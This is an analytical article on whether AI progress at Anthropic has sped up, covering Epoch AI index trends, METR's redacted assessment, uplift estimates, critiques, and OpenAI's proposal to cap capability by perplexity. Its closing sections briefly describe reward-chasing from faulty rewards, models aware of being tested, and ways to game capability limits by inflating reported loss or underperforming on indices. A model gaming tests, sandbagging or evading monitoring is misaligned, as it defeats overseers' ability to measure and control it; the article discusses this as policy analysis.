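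A single line predicted WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster, because a new record appears sooner. To remove this effect, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day, and it reached the same broad conclusions. The date of the change is less certain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October.

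In November 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a new record. The trend line for reasoning models, extended to the week of that score, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval.

One model is not enough to show that the trend has changed again. New records come at irregular intervals, and at the end of August the best score was still Fable 5's, about 2.5 points below the same trend line. Epoch AI also revises old scores as it adds data, so revisions could account for a point or two of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

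### The value of a point

Calculating a growth rate assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Suppose three models, each a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150. Their scores rise at a steady rate, but if the step from 140 to 150 took twice as much real improvement as the step from 130 to 140, progress was accelerating. The order of the models would be the same either way.

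One way to give a point a fixed meaning is to define it in terms of compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If so, each point corresponds to multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, and gaining twice as many points a year means squaring the yearly growth factor. For example, a company whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need it to grow a hundredfold.

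This makes a doubling very hard to achieve. METR expected no large acceleration at Anthropic for a similar reason. Because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, a company would probably need remarkable growth in its other inputs to speed up much.

The practical value of a point may also have changed over time. METR thinks growth in Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. For example, Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that growth in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as models solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

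The index also over-represents tasks that software can check, which may make recent progress look broader than it is. The time horizon is measured in a more natural unit, hours of human work, and its growth has accelerated too. But both measures rely on programming tasks, so they could share this bias.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after working with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, code counts, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

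In exchange, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions:

| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has the AECI grown since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
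| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| How much of the acceleration comes from using AI? | About 80% | Very uncertain |
| Will a bottleneck stop further progress within 12 months? | No sign of one | METR is not confident |

The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement. It is wider than the statistical interval because the scores can be misleading in ways that a fitted line doesn't capture. At the estimated rate, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

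Anthropic had published lower estimates of its own, at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 documentation and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 documentation. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Including them avoids the delay between training a model and selling it, but nobody outside the company can test them.

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found nothing likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, it does little to settle the public argument over whether compute will hold back research. A company can also double its pace well before it reaches a bottleneck that would prevent a tenfold speedup.

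### Attributing the acceleration to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has kept using more compute, but it was also doing so before October 2025, so the earlier slope already includes steady compute growth. A later disclosure supports this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

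Anthropic's spending on training, research and its own use of Claude rose almost fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Some of this spending paid for agents, so it is hard to separate the contribution of AI from that of extra compute for experiments.

According to Rodriguez, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude could first write code unaided for hours. Anthropic's researchers reported large speed-ups in their own areas. One said the team had found promising directions because people could try ten ideas on Claude and see which worked. The researchers mostly described AI as an assistant, though METR saw early signs of it contributing autonomously.

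If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by only about 1.7. Dividing the credit using logarithms gives almost the same multiplier, 1.74.

The timing is a weaker argument than it looks. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors merged only 2.5 times as much code as in the baseline period. If people used to spend half their time coding, Kwa's formula converts this to a researcher uplift of 1.6. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that progress grows with uplift to the power of 0.55, which would make the pace only 1.3 times as fast.

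METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. But if the overall pace has been about 1.9 times the old one throughout, the contribution of those causes must have fallen from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.1 while AI's contribution grew just enough to offset the fall, which would be quite a coincidence. The pace may instead have risen during the year, and there are too few model scores to rule this out.

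OpenAI explains its own recent progress differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that improvement in how well its models predict text accelerated steeply during 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. His measure covers only the first phase of training, and agents may help more with later phases. Still, his account is a reason not to assume that AI is the main cause whenever a company's progress speeds up.

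### Eight times the code, 1.9 times the progress

Anthropic's code count, its staff's estimates and its index have all risen, but by very different amounts:

| What someone measured | Increase | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8 times | 2021 to 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Working without AI | October 2026 |
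| Yearly gain on the AECI | 1.9 times | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 |

The code count and the index are easy to reconcile. Under Kwa's simplest formula and Greenblatt's exponent, eight times as much code corresponds to a pace about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to METR's 1.9, though the formula and the exponent are both uncertain enough that the match is partly luck.

*My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, gives a lower estimate of the same kind. It estimates a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall progress.

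The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is the average for staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model, and twice what people reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gives the polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

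An uplift of 12 would imply progress 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's estimate. The exponent would have to be about 0.26 instead of 0.55 to bring that down to 1.9, and extra research labour would then achieve much less than he thinks. More likely, the staff overestimated their gains or counted time saved on tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

A delay may also explain part of the gap. Models that finished training in October drew on months of research, much of it done with weaker assistants. If the October uplift was 12, capability growth should rise well above 1.9 times the old rate in 2027. If it stays near 1.9 times, that would be strong evidence that the polls overstate the uplift.

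### One jump or a steeper slope

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes how much the published scores prove. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and large runs tend to produce a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for this, he finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose a company normally gains 13 points a year, and one year a larger model adds another six. The company gains 19 points that year, about 1.5 times its usual rate, but the next year it gains 13 again. This is compatible with METR's finding that compute growth did not speed up, because compute can follow a steady long-run trend and still arrive in large steps.

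The unreleased models' scores are evidence against a single jump, as thezvi argues. Todd lists chance and catching up with competitors as other possible explanations for the Mythos result.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check that doesn't rely on Anthropic's index or on unreleased models. From Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gained 20.4 points, or 13 a year. The growth since then depends heavily on where the comparison ends:

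| Last model included | Released in 2026 | ECI score | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with 13 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 157.7 | 16 | 1.3 times |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 22 | 1.7 times |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | 18 | 1.4 times |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 174 | 24 | 1.9 times |

The estimate rises from 1.3 to 1.7 within 12 days and falls back to 1.4 by late July. At that point, the rise could reasonably have been read as a single jump, but Fable 5.2's score makes that less plausible. It scored 11.5 points more than Fable 5 after five months, while growth of 13 points a year would have added about 5.5. Another one-off jump could also explain this gain, but jumps every few months begin to look like a faster trend. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment, so the model's score is new evidence.

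#### The choice of baseline

Anthropic had also fallen behind its competitors before it sped up. Its best model was 1.9 points below Epoch AI's industry trend in February 2025 and 5.2 points below it in September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out. Fable 5 was half a point above the trend in June 2026. Starting the comparison when the company was far behind makes the earlier slope look flatter and the later one steeper.

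If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the industry trend, Anthropic would have gained about 16 points a year before it and 20 afterwards, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. This is a harsh test because it assumes all the lost ground was easy to recover, but it shows how much of the measured doubling could be Anthropic catching up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. As an alternative explanation, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

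Once Anthropic reached the frontier, its further progress could no longer be explained by catching up. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored close to it at the top of the index. If both companies stay above the earlier trend, the whole frontier will have accelerated.

#### How far to trust the assessment

METR reran its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a result of about two. She also describes a check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to compare Anthropic with its competitors. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it. These checks make it unlikely that an error in one benchmark or calculation matters much, but they can't increase the number of models.

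Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord by pointing out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were the only part of its analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may well be right, but readers can't check it or tell which of Ord's objections the redacted evidence addresses.

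METR's staff did not all agree either. METR attributes the estimate to most of the people who worked on the project, and says its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's summary in German.

METR is more credible because it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, and because its team had not expected much acceleration before seeing the data. Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, now says he was seriously wrong. People are more persuasive when they change their minds than when they find what they expected, but in this case others can't examine the evidence that changed their minds.

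Naam's evidence that agents handle much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. The evidence therefore doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic. But it makes assuming that messier work has sped up by the same amount risky.

### Anthropic's reply and its own limit

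Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post on the day METR published the assessment. In the post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

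McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. That policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development more closely.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That is below 2, but the difference is meaningless because the statistical interval on METR's own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Adding one new model or starting the baseline a few months earlier could move the estimate above 2.

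Anthropic has since answered part of the question in its share sale documents, where it says that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications. By counting expected models, the company avoided waiting for statistical certainty that might have come much too late. Such a threshold also needs a fixed baseline. If Anthropic compared each year with the year before, it would report no acceleration once it had doubled its pace and kept it there.

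### Perplexity as a limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to the capability of their models. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. As a yardstick, they suggested Pachocki's measure, perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

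L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^L

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, or loss. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. With natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76.

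Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them, and to set limits that nobody crosses until methods of monitoring AI reach a definite milestone. He argues that perplexity has stayed useful through many generations of models, while benchmarks have saturated. Perplexity also measures the result of research regardless of how much of the work machines did.

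Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Companies use different test texts and training data, and perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses advances made after the first phase of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's ECI score rose by 27 points over the same period.

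Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, which is above zero because some text is impossible to predict. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.50, and 58% if it is 0.65. Close to the floor, a small improvement in loss could bring a large improvement in ability, so a limit only slightly lower than the last one might be much more dangerous to pass. Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it.

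Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curves, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing it. IT之家 reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
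| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also expects companies to game a limit on loss. They now want a low loss because it helps them build a better model, but under a limit they would want the reported loss to stay high while their models kept improving. They could do this by changing how the model divides text into tokens. For example, a passage of 100 tokens with a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 91. If longer tokens reduce the count to 80 and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.14, although the model predicts the passage just as well. Measuring loss per character on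 a shared, secret text would prevent this, but companies could still shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

That shift could make models less safe, because faulty rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan warns that a limit on the first phase of training would push companies to rely more on rewards. Anthropic's larger recent models scored lower for misalignment in its automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

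Kaplan suggests combining capability indices such as the ECI with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor.

A capability index would show the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3, but a limit on the index would give companies a reason to score badly. They could test a model with fewer tools or a lower effort setting, or stop training it on the kinds of task the index includes. The auditors would therefore need to run the tests themselves, on unreleased models, with the same tools the company's researchers use.
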